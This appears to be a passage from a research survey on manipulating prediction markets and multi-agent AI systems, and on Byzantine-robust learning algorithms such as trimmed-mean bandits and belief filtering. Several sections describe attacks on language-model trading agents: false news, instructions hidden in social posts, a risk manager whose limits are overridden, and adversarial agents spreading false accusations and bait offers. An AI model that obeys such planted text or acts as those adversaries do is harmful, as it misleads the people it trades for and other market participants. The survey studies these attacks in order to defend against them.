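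Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimate how much trading it would take to get a false price into the news. In trades from 2024 and 2025, a move of five percentage points typically went with about $22,000 of one-sided trading, in markets where they could detect an effect. Obscure markets took less money to move, but news articles rarely quoted them. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move took about $5,000, and 0.55 percent of such moves led to a quotation within a week. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were $57,000 and 6.9 percent. Dividing the dollar amount by the quotation rate gives between $0.7 million and $1 million of trading per quoted move, whether the market is prominent or obscure.

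A national campaign could afford that, especially as a manipulator can later sell the contracts and recover part of the money. However, the estimate comes from ordinary trading, in which real news may cause both the price move and the article. If the price later moves back, the article that quoted it may not change. *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Kalshi's defence that other buyers cancel out attempts to manipulate the odds. Even if they do, readers may already have seen the false number.

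A week before the midterms, Polymarket said it had investigated "dozens" of related bets. At least two cases went to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, according to a source quoted by NPR. NPR says the investigations covered both insider trading and manipulation, but the specific cases it reports involve suspected insiders. In April, Kalshi banned and fined several candidates for betting on themselves, and in May, campaign staff told NPR they had made thousands of dollars using private polls. Polymarket's head of investigations described how someone might open several accounts to move the odds, but only as a hypothetical.

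Like insider trading in shares, bets based on private polls break the rules but probably make the odds more accurate. A candidate's bet on themselves is harder to interpret because it may reflect private information or an attempt to look stronger, a tactic politicians have tried before.

The final odds correctly pointed to a Democratic win, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets beat poll-based forecasts only near election day, as the polls became stale. Neither finding rules out manipulation earlier in the campaign, since a price that is wrong for days in September can still recover by November.

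Unmanipulated odds can also mislead people. In June 2026 the markets favoured Spencer Pratt to advance from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and when he lost, right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud. But even when a market's odds are accurate, candidates with a 70 percent chance will lose three times in ten.

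## Attacks that combine the three threats

When someone trades to push up a candidate's odds and a newspaper quotes those odds, the same false number is market manipulation for traders and injected content for readers. False content can also move prices. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. If the hackers had bet on a fall, the post would have misled traders in the same way, but it would have been market manipulation as well as injected content.

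The three threats are hardest to separate in groups of language-model agents that trade or bargain. Each agent uses a language model to read news, posts or offers and then choose an action, such as buying a share. The text can mislead the agent with false evidence, much as a fake review misleads a shopper, or it can contain an instruction. An agent that obeys the instruction no longer follows the agreed procedure, so a single post can turn an honest participant into an adversarial one.

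### False evidence and hidden instructions

Wang and Saxena compared the two routes on a simple agent that read price data and news about 15 American shares and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because private investors who trade on news probably need something fast and cheap. Made-up financial news changed 62 percent of its decisions, while text that tried to override its instructions changed 14 percent. None of 150 decisions changed when the researchers reran the agent with nothing added.

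The difference makes sense because the agent's job is to act on news, so a false report doesn't have to override anything. The agent also had no way to check where a report came from, and credible-sounding wording affected it more than the claim itself did. False technical indicators changed 91 percent of its decisions when it would otherwise have held, but only 12 percent when it would otherwise have bought, since the real indicators already favoured buying. Larger models, including GPT-5, resisted some kinds of false evidence but not false reports of specific events.

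One post reaches every agent that reads the feed, and similar agents are likely to react in the same way. They might all sell at once, moving the price as a single large manipulator would. But their orders would be genuine, so an exchange looking for spoofing would find nothing wrong.

### Where a false signal survives

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents can catch what one agent misses. In each team, analysts read the news, social posts and market data, researchers argued for and against buying, a trader proposed a decision, and a risk manager made the final one. The teams traded Bitcoin and four technology shares, using data from 61 trading days in early 2026.

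One adversary could only plant content on the web, while another could tamper with one agent's instructions. The table shows how often each attack produced the decision the adversary wanted, counting only days when the team would have decided differently without the attack.

| Attack | Adversary wants a sale | Adversary wants a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| False news for an analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
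| Instructions hidden in social posts for an analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Biased researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader with a reversed goal | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager with its limits overridden | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager was the most damaging agent to compromise because it acted last and nobody checked its decision. In the first two rows, planted content made up a tenth of what the analyst read. Raising the share of false news to 80 percent increased the success rate for purchases only from 19 to 31 percent, so feeding one analyst mostly false news was far less effective than controlling the risk manager.

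Hidden instructions worked at least as well as false news in this study, but less well in Wang and Saxena's tests. The two studies used different models and counted success differently (Wang and Saxena counted any change of decision), so it isn't clear which kind of text is more dangerous in general.

To study structure separately, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts and arranged them in four ways. These are the success rates of false news when the agents ran on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

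| How the team decides | Adversary wants a sale | Adversary wants a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts take a majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading the others', then average them | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent weighs all the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Majority voting among three analysts was the best defence against false sales and the worst against false purchases. It protects against one misled analyst only when the two honest analysts agree. On 45 percent of the days when an adversary could have changed the decision to a purchase, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one misled analyst was enough to complete a majority. When the adversary reached two analysts, the success rate rose to 69 percent.

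With a second model, Qwen3-235B, the structures didn't rank consistently. False news that pushed for a sale worked best (29 percent) against the team whose analysts revised their reports, perhaps because the analysts spread the false news among themselves. All four structures still resisted attacks aimed at purchases better than a single agent did, though sometimes only slightly.

### What the attacks cost

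An attack can change a trading decision without costing the portfolio money. Na and colleagues estimated the effect of changing one day's decision on a $100,000 portfolio that could own assets but not bet against them. Attacks on the risk manager changed 97 percent of decisions, but the average loss was only $43 per attempt, and the typical successful attack cost nothing. For example, an order to sell shares that the portfolio doesn't own has no effect. Reversing the trader's goal earned the portfolio an average of $40 per attempt because of a few very profitable days, although the typical successful attack lost $85.

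Sustained attacks reduced returns more. Without an attack, the majority-vote team on GPT-4.1 beat the return from holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points. False news that encouraged purchases cut this lead to 0.3 points. The lead of the team with one decision-maker fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. The most profitable team lost the most, but these returns cover only three months and ignore trading costs, so they are weak evidence about which structure investors should prefer.

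*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced false social posts from the first reader to the final trade. The trading system ran on GPT-4o-mini and had separate analysts for social posts, news and company finances, with a coordinator that combined their reports. It traded Apple shares in a replay of November 2021. The adversary's posts made up 15 to 75 percent of what the social analyst read.

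Posts that were positive or negative at random did not reduce returns, presumably because they largely cancelled out. Posts that were always negative lowered the forecast of the analyst who read them. The coordinator's forecast fell by roughly half as much, since the other two analysts hadn't read the posts. Compared with a run without false posts, the month's return was 0.6 percentage points lower when 15 percent of the posts were false, 3.2 points lower at 30 percent and 4.4 points lower at 75 percent, so most of the loss occurred while false posts were still a minority.

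A single agent that read everything itself lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, even at the lowest share of false posts. Two designs with several coordinators lost no more than 1.3 points. In one, a coordinator looked for reasons to buy, another looked for reasons to sell, and a third combined their views. In the other, three coordinators compared different pairs of sources. Results were similar with a different language model.

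These results come from one share in one month, and the adversaries never adapted to the team's behaviour. Sua and colleagues also assumed that the false posts would get past any filter. In a month when the share price fell, posts that were always negative might even have improved the team's returns.

Adding agents doesn't help if they only discuss the same false report. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false news changed 74 percent of decisions when agents debated as equals, but only 9 percent when specialist agents reported to a single agent that made the decision.

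### False claims and bait offers

The trading teams mostly faced false content. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a marketplace in which adversaries could also make offers. Each of 18 honest agents produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. ("Honest" means only that these agents weren't planted to do harm; they could still cheat for their own gain.) An agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. To prevent this, two agents could let a neutral mediator carry out their trade. Mediation gave the honest agents the highest total benefit of the eight arrangements Ng and Shen tested.

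Sixteen adversaries joined in three waves during the 200 rounds. In the comparison run, they followed a fixed rule and always cheated. Ng and Shen then replaced them with language-model agents, whose instructions they improved over six versions. The most effective version mixed false claims with a flood of bait offers. The claims added uncheckable accusations about motives to details of real trades that agents could check. The offers used up the honest agents' production and the limited amount of text they could process. In the 50 rounds after the first adversaries arrived, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Over the whole run, honest agents' benefit was 13.3 percent lower than in the comparison run.

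This attack combined all three threats. The accusations were injected content. The flood of messages worked like denial of service, although every message arrived. The bait offers resembled spoofed orders, because the adversaries never intended to honour them. Mediation could protect a trade once two honest agents had agreed on it, but it couldn't help them find each other among the bait offers.

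The 13.3 percent loss is on top of whatever damage the simple cheats had already done. It also covers the 50 rounds before any adversary arrived. If those rounds went equally well in both runs, the loss in the other 150 was about 17 percent. The market still didn't collapse, and honest agents still gained from taking part in every round.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the exact figure is uncertain. The first version was meant to do harm but raised honest agents' benefit by 14 percent, a change as large in the other direction. Ng and Shen suggest that those adversaries acted as useful trading partners, but chance may explain part of either result. None of the six versions used bait offers alone, so the experiment also can't show how much the combination added. The evidence from shared training is better on this point, because Severi and colleagues tested dropped and poisoned updates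 separately and together.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies another mixed attack, in which one language-model agent runs many fraudulent seller accounts with differently worded listings. Buyers may think they are comparing independent sellers when every offer comes from the same agent.

### Several readers of one source

Agents can also fail to be independent when they have different owners and run on different models. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether three language models could settle prediction markets by deciding whether events had happened. All three models received the same search results for each of 1,189 questions. Each was right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right with probability

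$$0.82^3+3(0.82)^2(0.18)\approx 0.91.$$

The actual figure was 83 percent, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

Adding more models of this kind would help very little. Suppose N agents are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that are right as

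$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

This is the same variance that N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents would give. When ρ is 0.6, three agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to less than 1.7.

Models can make the same mistakes without any adversary. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

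An adversary could plant a misleading page where all the agents will find it. Kota warns that such a page would reach every model through the shared search, but lists this as a limitation and does not test it. If all three models then gave the same wrong answer, their agreement would show only that the page was persuasive. A guarantee that tolerates one Byzantine agent in three would not help, because all three would be wrong even though the adversary controlled none of them.

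Kota suggests that disagreement among the models could serve as a warning, for instance if a false page convinces only two of them. On ordinary questions, the majority was right 88 percent of the time when the models were unanimous and 58 percent when they were split. But a false page that convinced every model would not trigger this warning.

When the models discussed their answers, accuracy was only 76 percent. Kota blames persuasive wrong arguments for the drop, but the models changed only 88 answers during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which is far too few to account for it.

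### Classifying by means or by effect

The three threats differ mainly in their methods, which are silence, false content and false trades. Attacks can instead be classified by what is wrong with the information honest agents receive, which may be missing, biased, or too difficult or expensive to obtain or check. Computer security already classifies attacks partly by effect. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's three standard goals as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Biased information is roughly a failure of integrity, and missing information is roughly a failure of availability.

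The two classifications cut across each other, since each means can have each effect.

| Means | Missing information | Biased information | Costly information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | A jammed phone's update never arrives | Dropping only the favourable reports lowers an average | A server has to wait for delayed updates |
| False content | Junk posts crowd honest ones out of a feed | Fake reviews raise a bad product's rating | Agents spend time checking false accusations |
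| False trades | Traders stop reading an order book they distrust | Spoofed orders suggest demand that doesn't exist | Agents have to sort through bait offers |

An attack's effect is the better guide for honest agents choosing a defence. If information is missing, they need another route to it, because discarding suspicious reports won't bring it back. If it is biased, they need sources with independent errors. If it takes too many resources to obtain, limiting unanswered offers, or charging a small fee to make them, may help more than better lie detection. A mixed attack may need more than one of these measures. In the marketplace, for example, mediation dealt with cheating but didn't reduce the flood of offers.

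How an attack is carried out matters more for stopping it at its source, because the method helps determine who can act. A network operator can look for a jammer and a platform can close a fake account, but neither can cancel a false order on an exchange.

Prediction market settlement shows how a defence can target the effects of an attack. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contract settled as "yes" although no qualifying deal existed and someone had challenged the result. Trading on the contract had reached about $7 million. Because such errors can happen, manipulators can buy nearly worthless contracts on the losing side and then try to get the false outcome accepted.

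Liu and colleagues propose separate measures against wrong settlements and failures to settle. To prevent wrong settlements, people who vote on a disputed outcome must put up deposits, which they lose if a later review finds that they voted for a false one. Controlling the vote must require deposits at least as large as the possible gain from cheating. To make sure that enough people vote, the system pays them to check the evidence. In simulations based on Polymarket's records, this cost no more than about $120 for 99 percent of the disputes that the system accepted, assuming a mid-range cost of checking. Neither measure requires anyone to work out why a proposed outcome was wrong, which is useful because more than half of the challenges in the records concerned proposals that someone had simply submitted too early.

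## Resistance by discarding extreme reports

An agent that can't tell which of its neighbours are lying can still limit how far any lie moves its estimates. The usual method is the trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and f smallest reports and averages the rest, much as diving competitions drop the judges' highest and lowest scores. As before, f is the maximum number of Byzantine agents among any one agent's neighbours, and honest agents know its value.

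### The filter step by step

Zhu and colleagues combine the trimmed mean with UCB1. Every agent tries all the arms itself. After each round it tells its neighbours how often it has tried each arm and what average reward it received. To choose its next arm, an honest agent goes through four steps for each arm:

1. It drops every neighbour who has tried the arm too little. If the agent has tried the arm $n$ times, a neighbour needs at least $n/\kappa$ tries, where κ is a number from 1 up to (but not including) 2. With κ = 1.5, an agent with 90 tries keeps only neighbours with at least 60.
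2. It discards the f highest and f lowest averages among the remaining neighbours. If only 2f neighbours or fewer remain, it ignores them all.
3. It averages the surviving reports with its own average, giving each the same weight.
4. It adds an exploration bonus, then picks the arm with the highest total.

The bonus is $\sqrt{2g\ln t/n}$. When the agent has only its own data, g is 1 and the rule is the same as UCB1. When b reports survive,

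$$g=\frac{\kappa}{4}+\frac{\kappa}{4(b+1)}+\frac{1}{(b+1)^2},$$

which is always below 1. The agent then explores less, because the combined estimate should be more accurate than its own.

Suppose f is 1 and an agent's own average for an arm is 0.50. Its neighbours have all tried the arm often enough, and they report 0.47, 0.52, 0.55 and a false 0.05. The plain average of all five figures is 0.418. The filter discards 0.55 and 0.05, and the remaining three figures average 0.497. The four honest figures average 0.51, so the filter reduces the error from 0.092 to 0.013, although it also discards one honest report. With κ = 1.5, g is 0.61. After 1,000 rounds and 100 tries of the arm, the bonus is 0.29, compared with 0.37 under UCB1.

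If an adversary also jams two of the honest neighbours, only two reports arrive, one of them false. Discarding the highest and the lowest would leave none, so the agent falls back on its own average of 0.50 and the full bonus of 0.37. The agent loses its neighbours' help, but the false report still has no effect.

Step 1 keeps out honest neighbours whose averages are still too noisy to be useful. It isn't meant to catch liars, who can claim any number of tries.

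### Why a surviving lie does little harm

A cleverer liar would report a believable figure. If the false figure in the example were 0.48 instead of 0.05, the filter would discard 0.47 and 0.55 and keep the false figure. But both discarded reports would be honest, so the false figure would fall between two honest ones.

The same is true for any f. Suppose s false reports survive. There are at most f false reports in total, so at most f − s of the discarded ones are false. The filter discarded f reports from the top, so at least s of those are honest, and likewise at the bottom. Each surviving lie can therefore be paired with an honest report above it and another below it, without using any honest report twice. If $x^-$ and $x^+$ are the two honest reports, the lie equals

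$$\beta x^-+(1-\beta)x^+$$

for some β between 0 and 1. For example, 0.48 is seven-eighths of 0.47 plus one-eighth of 0.55. The agent's estimate is then a weighted average of honest figures only, just with different weights from the ones it intended.

This protects the agent because every honest average approaches the same true value. After 100 tries, an honest average is typically off by at most 0.05, and after 10,000 tries by at most 0.005. As these errors shrink, so does the range of false reports that can get past trimming, so a liar loses influence even if it keeps lying until the last round. Silencing honest neighbours doesn't get a report from outside this range accepted, because the agent ignores all reports when it has too few to trim.

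The rest of the proof follows the one for UCB1. Zhu and colleagues use the same standard inequality to show that the filtered estimate rarely misses the true value by more than the bonus. They apply it as if the weights were fixed in advance, although the weights depend on the reports. The exact constants in the guarantees rely on that assumption, so they are somewhat uncertain. The pairing argument does not rely on it.

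### Never worse, and better with 3f + 1 neighbours

The proof replaces the 8 in the UCB1 bound with 8g. Since g is never above 1, each honest agent's regret stays within the bound for an agent learning alone. This holds for any network, including one where an agent has no neighbours. κ is limited because, with one surviving report, κ = 2 would make g equal to 1 and the agent would gain nothing.

The group's total regret is strictly below the sum of the lone agents' bounds if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours. This number comes from the case of the honest agent that has tried a given arm least. Its honest neighbours have all tried the arm at least as often, so step 1 can drop only Byzantine neighbours, of which there are at most f. At least 2f + 1 neighbours remain. Trimming removes 2f of their reports and leaves at least one, so the agent's g is below 1.

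By this argument, only one agent per arm is sure to benefit at any moment, and which agent that is may change over time, so the guaranteed saving for a group of 100 honest agents may be small. Even for an agent with many neighbours, g can't fall below one quarter, so the agent's guaranteed regret can't fall much below a quarter of the UCB1 bound. This is because Zhu and colleagues, when calculating the estimate's accuracy, allow for half its weight to rest on a single honest neighbour.

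They also derive a lower limit on regret. An agent with N neighbours can use at most N − 2f of their reports, plus its own data, so its regret grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{\ln T}{N-2f+1}.$$

The printed theorem contains an extra factor of $\ln T$ that its proof doesn't support. With ten neighbours and f = 2, the agent can at best do as well as it would with seven sources of data. Hu and colleagues quote a version of this as a limit on any method, but the proof relies on counting the reports that this particular filter discards, so it doesn't rule out a better filter.

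### Why repeated averaging fails with the same filter

In many earlier algorithms, cooperating agents exchange their current estimates, which already include what others told them. Each agent averages its neighbours' estimates and then adjusts the result for its own latest reward. This spreads information across a large network, and adding a trimmed mean looks like an easy way to resist extreme reports.

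Zhu and colleagues show that discarding extreme reports doesn't work. In one example, four agents all hear one another, and one of them is Byzantine. An arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 1/2. The Byzantine agent always reports 1/3. Each honest agent receives three estimates, discards the highest and the lowest, and averages the middle one with its own.

After the first try, every honest estimate is either 0 or 1. If an agent's two honest neighbours disagree, which happens half the time, the false 1/3 is the middle value and is kept. The middle value is therefore 5/12 on average, and averaging it with the agent's own estimate gives 11/24, or about 0.458. The agents then share these biased estimates and use them in the next round of averaging. New rewards don't push the estimates back up, because a new reward is as likely to lower an agent's record as to raise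 it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected estimate never rises above 11/24.

In their own algorithm, agents report only the averages of rewards they received themselves. The first estimate is just as biased, but the agents discard it and start again from better data. After 100 tries each, the honest averages are almost always well above 1/3, so the filter discards the false report and keeps the lower of the two honest ones. The expected estimate is then about 0.486, rising to about 0.499 after 10,000 tries.

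If the best arm and the runner-up have true averages of 0.50 and 0.45, an error of 0.04 in each estimate can reverse their order, because a liar can understate the first and overstate the second. In a simulation with ten agents, one of them Byzantine, regret seemed to grow linearly for two algorithms that used repeated averaging, even with a trimmed mean and a network in which every agent heard from all the others.

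Repeated trimmed averaging works when agents only need to agree. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied, for instance, could settle on any point within the region of their starting positions. But a bandit agent needs an accurate estimate, because even a small persistent bias can make it choose the wrong arm permanently.

### Where the simulations and the theory part

In their main simulations, Zhu and colleagues used four arms with averages of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. Byzantine agents reported 0.40 for the best arm and 0.50 for the second best. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds.

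In a network of five agents, one of them Byzantine, where each link was present with probability 0.8, every honest agent did better than it would have alone. The 3f + 1 condition would require every possible link in this network, so it seems stricter than necessary here. Regret didn't steadily rise or fall as κ increased, so there was no simple rule for choosing κ.

With ten agents, two of them Byzantine, the agents did better the more links the network had, as long as the links stayed fixed. Cooperation did worse than learning alone only when the links changed at random from round to round. In theory, the groups should still have the better guarantee, since Zhu and colleagues prove that it is enough for every agent to have 3f + 1 neighbours with some positive probability in each round. But that probability can be tiny. All ten agents have the required seven neighbours in only about 5 percent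 of rounds if each link is active 80 percent of the time, and in about three rounds in 100 billion if each link is active half the time. The proof then gives an advantage that doesn't grow with time.

Another test suggests that the condition does matter when links change. Zhu and colleagues compared two changing networks, both with f = 1 and an average of 4.5 neighbours per honest agent. In one network every honest agent always had at least four neighbours, while in the other the number varied freely. They attribute the large difference in performance between the groups to the guaranteed minimum.

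They also simulated ten advertising firms choosing among 20 advertisements, with some firms lying to the rest. In the harsher version, the liars knew everything, including how the filter worked. They tried to do as much damage as possible while surviving the filter, so for the best advertisement they sent each victim the second-lowest average among the reports it would keep, and for every other advertisement the second-highest. The honest firms still did well, about as well as when the liars added random errors. This is good evidence for the pairing argument, which is meant to show that lies like these are harmless.

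The exploration bonus was larger than necessary. Cutting it to about a third of its size substantially reduced regret with both 4 and 20 arms, as a similar change does for UCB1. However, nobody has proved a bound for this version.

### Larger gains with fewer messages

DeMABAR, Hu and colleagues' algorithm, also trims extreme reports, but it divides time into epochs, each longer than the last. At the start of each epoch, an agent uses its latest estimates to plan how often to try each arm. An arm that seems to be 0.1 behind the best gets about nine times as many tries as one that seems to be 0.3 behind. Neighbouring agents divide these tries among themselves.

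The agents exchange their totals at the end of the epoch. Each agent drops neighbours who planned too few tries of an arm, trims the highest and lowest averages, and estimates the gaps again. If dropping neighbours would leave too few, the agent relaxes this requirement and includes them all before trimming. The agents never eliminate an arm, so if false data make the best arm look poor in one epoch, they can correct this later.

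Write α for the known upper limit on the Byzantine share of an agent's neighbours, which must be below one half. (With 3f + 1 neighbours, the share that Zhu and colleagues allow for is always below one third.) The largest part of DeMABAR's regret bound is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\sum_{k}\frac{(\ln T)^2}{v\,\Delta_k},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap of arm k and v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. Doubling v halves the bound. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues has no such v in its guarantee, but it has only one factor of $\ln T$.

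Over ten million choices, $\ln T$ is about 16. If α is one quarter, the factor in front is 2, so an agent needs a neighbourhood of more than 32 before DeMABAR's formula gives the smaller number. This calculation leaves out the constants, which are large. As α approaches one half, the bound grows without limit, because trimming leaves almost no honest reports to outweigh the false ones.

The saving in messages is clearer. With 25 agents and ten million choices, each agent using DeMABAR broadcasts at most 19 times, while an agent using Zhu and colleagues' method broadcasts after every choice. But each DeMABAR broadcast carries a lot of information, so an adversary who can briefly jam the network at the right moments might do more harm.

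In simulations with two Byzantine agents, DeMABAR had lower regret than the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues. But agents who never communicated did about as well as those using DeMABAR when they ran a more advanced bandit algorithm than UCB1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the simulated network was too small to show the benefits of cooperation and expect a clear advantage in larger ones, which may be right given the formula.

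They also tested an adversary who alters the rewards that every agent receives. Under this attack, the regret of Zhu and colleagues' algorithm grew almost linearly. Trimming protects an agent from its neighbours' false reports, but the agent always keeps its own average, which is also false in this case.

### When honest agents differ

The pairing argument shows that a false report that isn't discarded stays within the range of honest reports. This is reassuring only if that range shrinks, and it won't if honest agents have different tastes or conditions.

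*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) studies this case with a central server. The server tries to learn each arm's average reward across the whole population, which differs somewhat from each client's own average. In one example, a base station uses reports from devices in different places to find the radio channel that works best across its area.

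A plain average gives no protection, since one client can report an enormous negative number for the best arm. The server instead uses a median of means. It divides the clients into groups, averages each group's reports, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server makes 25 groups of four. At most 10 groups contain a Byzantine client, so at least 15 contain only honest clients, and the median must lie within the range of the honest groups' averages. Averaging within groups makes that range narrower than the range of individual reports.

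The range doesn't shrink to zero, though, because each client learns only about its own conditions from more tries. Recruiting more clients doesn't help either if the same share of them is Byzantine. Demirel and colleagues therefore find an unavoidable margin of error. Their algorithm can rule out arms worse than the best by more than this margin (plus a small amount chosen by the designer), and regret from those arms grows only logarithmically with time. It isn't guaranteed to separate arms that are closer together. As with DeMABAR, fewer than half the participants may be Byzantine, and the server must be given the limit.

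A trimmed average of restaurant reviews could probably protect an excellent restaurant from being rated below a terrible one, but it couldn't reliably rank two good restaurants whose honest ratings vary with people's tastes.

### Filtering beliefs

Filtering is harder when agents want to know which of several hypotheses is true, because each report is a list of probabilities, and a list can be false even when no single number in it is extreme.

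Su and Vaidya propose two ways to handle this. The more direct one treats each list as a point in space, with one dimension for each of the m hypotheses. By Tverberg's theorem, any (m + 1)f + 1 points can be split into f + 1 groups so that the regions they span share a point. At least one group contains only honest reports, so the shared point is safe in the same sense as the kernel of Chen and colleagues. An agent finds such a point for every selection of (m + 1)f + 1 reports and averages the results with its own belief. It then adds evidence from its own observations.

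This is extremely slow. With 20 reports, three hypotheses and two liars, an agent must find 167,960 such points in every round. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding even one exactly, as Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) point out in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*.

Su and Vaidya's less computationally demanding method compares hypotheses two at a time. For each pair, an agent keeps a single number, its log odds in favour of one over the other. It discards the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' log odds, averages the rest with its own, and adds its own evidence. Each round takes computation proportional to $m^2 n\log n$ for m hypotheses and n agents, mostly for sorting.

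Both methods average beliefs repeatedly, which failed for bandits. They succeed here partly because the agents don't need an exact number, only log odds that keep growing in favour of the truth. Each agent also adds the evidence from all its observations so far in every round, not just the latest one. If an observation favours the truth by one unit on average, the agent adds one unit in the first round, two in the second and 100 in the hundredth, for a total of 5,050 after 100 rounds. A false report that isn't discarded is always between two honest values, so it can't hold back this growth for long.

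The method is good for finding out which hypothesis is true, but the probabilities it produces overstate how strong the evidence is. An agent who counted each of those 100 observations once would have only 100 units of evidence.

The method also places a requirement on the network that remains after deleting all the Byzantine agents and any choice of up to f more incoming links from each honest agent. This remaining network must always contain exactly one group of agents who can all reach one another and hear from nobody outside the group, and its members must together have enough evidence to identify the truth. Su and Vaidya prove that no method based on reaching agreement can work under a weaker condition. Their geometric method needs a much stronger condition, with up to mf links deleted per agent.

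### A lighter rule for beliefs

Mitra and colleagues have agents take the minimum of several beliefs instead of averaging them. Each agent keeps private beliefs, based only on its own observations, and a second set that it shares with its neighbours. To update its shared belief in a hypothesis, it discards the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' beliefs and adopts the smallest value among the remaining beliefs and its own private belief. It then rescales its shared beliefs so that they add up to one. An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours uses only its private beliefs.

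Taking the smallest number works because some agents can rule out a false hypothesis on their own. Their belief in it falls towards zero, and this low value spreads through the network. Without trimming, though, a single lying agent who reported zero belief in the true hypothesis would make its neighbours adopt zero too, and nobody could recover from that.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, f is 1, and an agent's own observations leave it undecided, with a belief of 0.5 in each. Three honest neighbours report beliefs in the truth of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, while a liar reports 0. The agent discards 0 and 0.70, then takes the smallest remaining number, which is its own 0.5. For the false hypothesis, the honest neighbours report 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the liar reports 1. The agent discards 1 and 0.30 and takes 0.35. After rescaling, its belief in the truth is 0.5/0.85, so it has risen from 0.5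 to about 0.59 despite the liar.

This rule needs enough informed agents. An agent is informed about a pair of hypotheses if it can tell them apart from its own observations. For each pair, any agent who hears from at least 2f + 1 informed or marked agents is also marked, and this step repeats until no more agents can be marked. If every agent ends up informed or marked for every pair, all the honest agents eventually become certain of the truth. A computer can check this condition quickly. With f = 1, the condition requires at least three informed agents for each pair, unless every agent is informed.

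False hypotheses lose support exponentially fast, but the guaranteed speed depends on whether some agents may be liars. In a connected network with only honest agents, everyone learns at least as fast as the best-informed agent would alone. With liars, Mitra and colleagues can guarantee only the speed of the least informed honest agent among those who can tell the hypotheses apart. This makes sense because an expert's unusually low belief in a false hypothesis can look just like a liar's report, so the filter may discard it.

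In their simulation, nine agents considered three hypotheses, and one adversary kept reporting a belief of 0.1 in the true one. The honest agents never recovered under two common averaging rules but reached the truth under the new rule, which confirms that trimming helps against that attack. The simulation didn't include either of Su and Vaidya's methods, so it can't show which resistant rule learns fastest in practice.

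### How sharing spreads false observations

The methods above defend against false messages. If an adversary has altered the observations themselves, honest agents may spread the damage by passing them on. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) examines how this spread depends on what the agents share.

Suppose N agents face an adversary with a corruption budget of Γ. The agents may share every individual reward, running totals for each arm, or only the name of the arm they recommend. Shi measures the effective corruption by counting each alteration once for every separate estimate that includes it. When agents share individual rewards, each of the N agents adds a false reward to its own records, so the effective corruption is NΓ. With running totals, the effective corruption is only Γ because all agents use a single common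 estimate. It is also Γ with recommendations, because only the agent that observed the false reward uses it. In Shi's bounds, and in simulations with up to 20 agents, corruption caused about N times as much regret when agents shared individual rewards.

This N-fold difference is doubtful as a general rule. An agent who receives every individual reward can add them up to get the same totals as agents who share running totals, so the two groups have the same information. The difference seems to come from the exploration bonus, whose allowance for corruption is N times as large when agents share individual rewards.

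However, sharing observations changes who is affected, because it dilutes the corruption but spreads it to every agent. Suppose ten agents have each shown an advertisement 100 times, and an adversary adds five fake clicks to one agent's record. If the agents keep separate records, that agent's average rises by 0.05. If they pool their records, everyone's average rises by 0.005. When the best advertisement's true click rate is 0.03 higher than this one's, the fake clicks could mislead one agent if records are separate and none if they are pooled. With 50 fake clicks, the increases are 0.5 and 0.05, so separate records would still limit the harm to one agent, but all ten could be misled if they pool their records.

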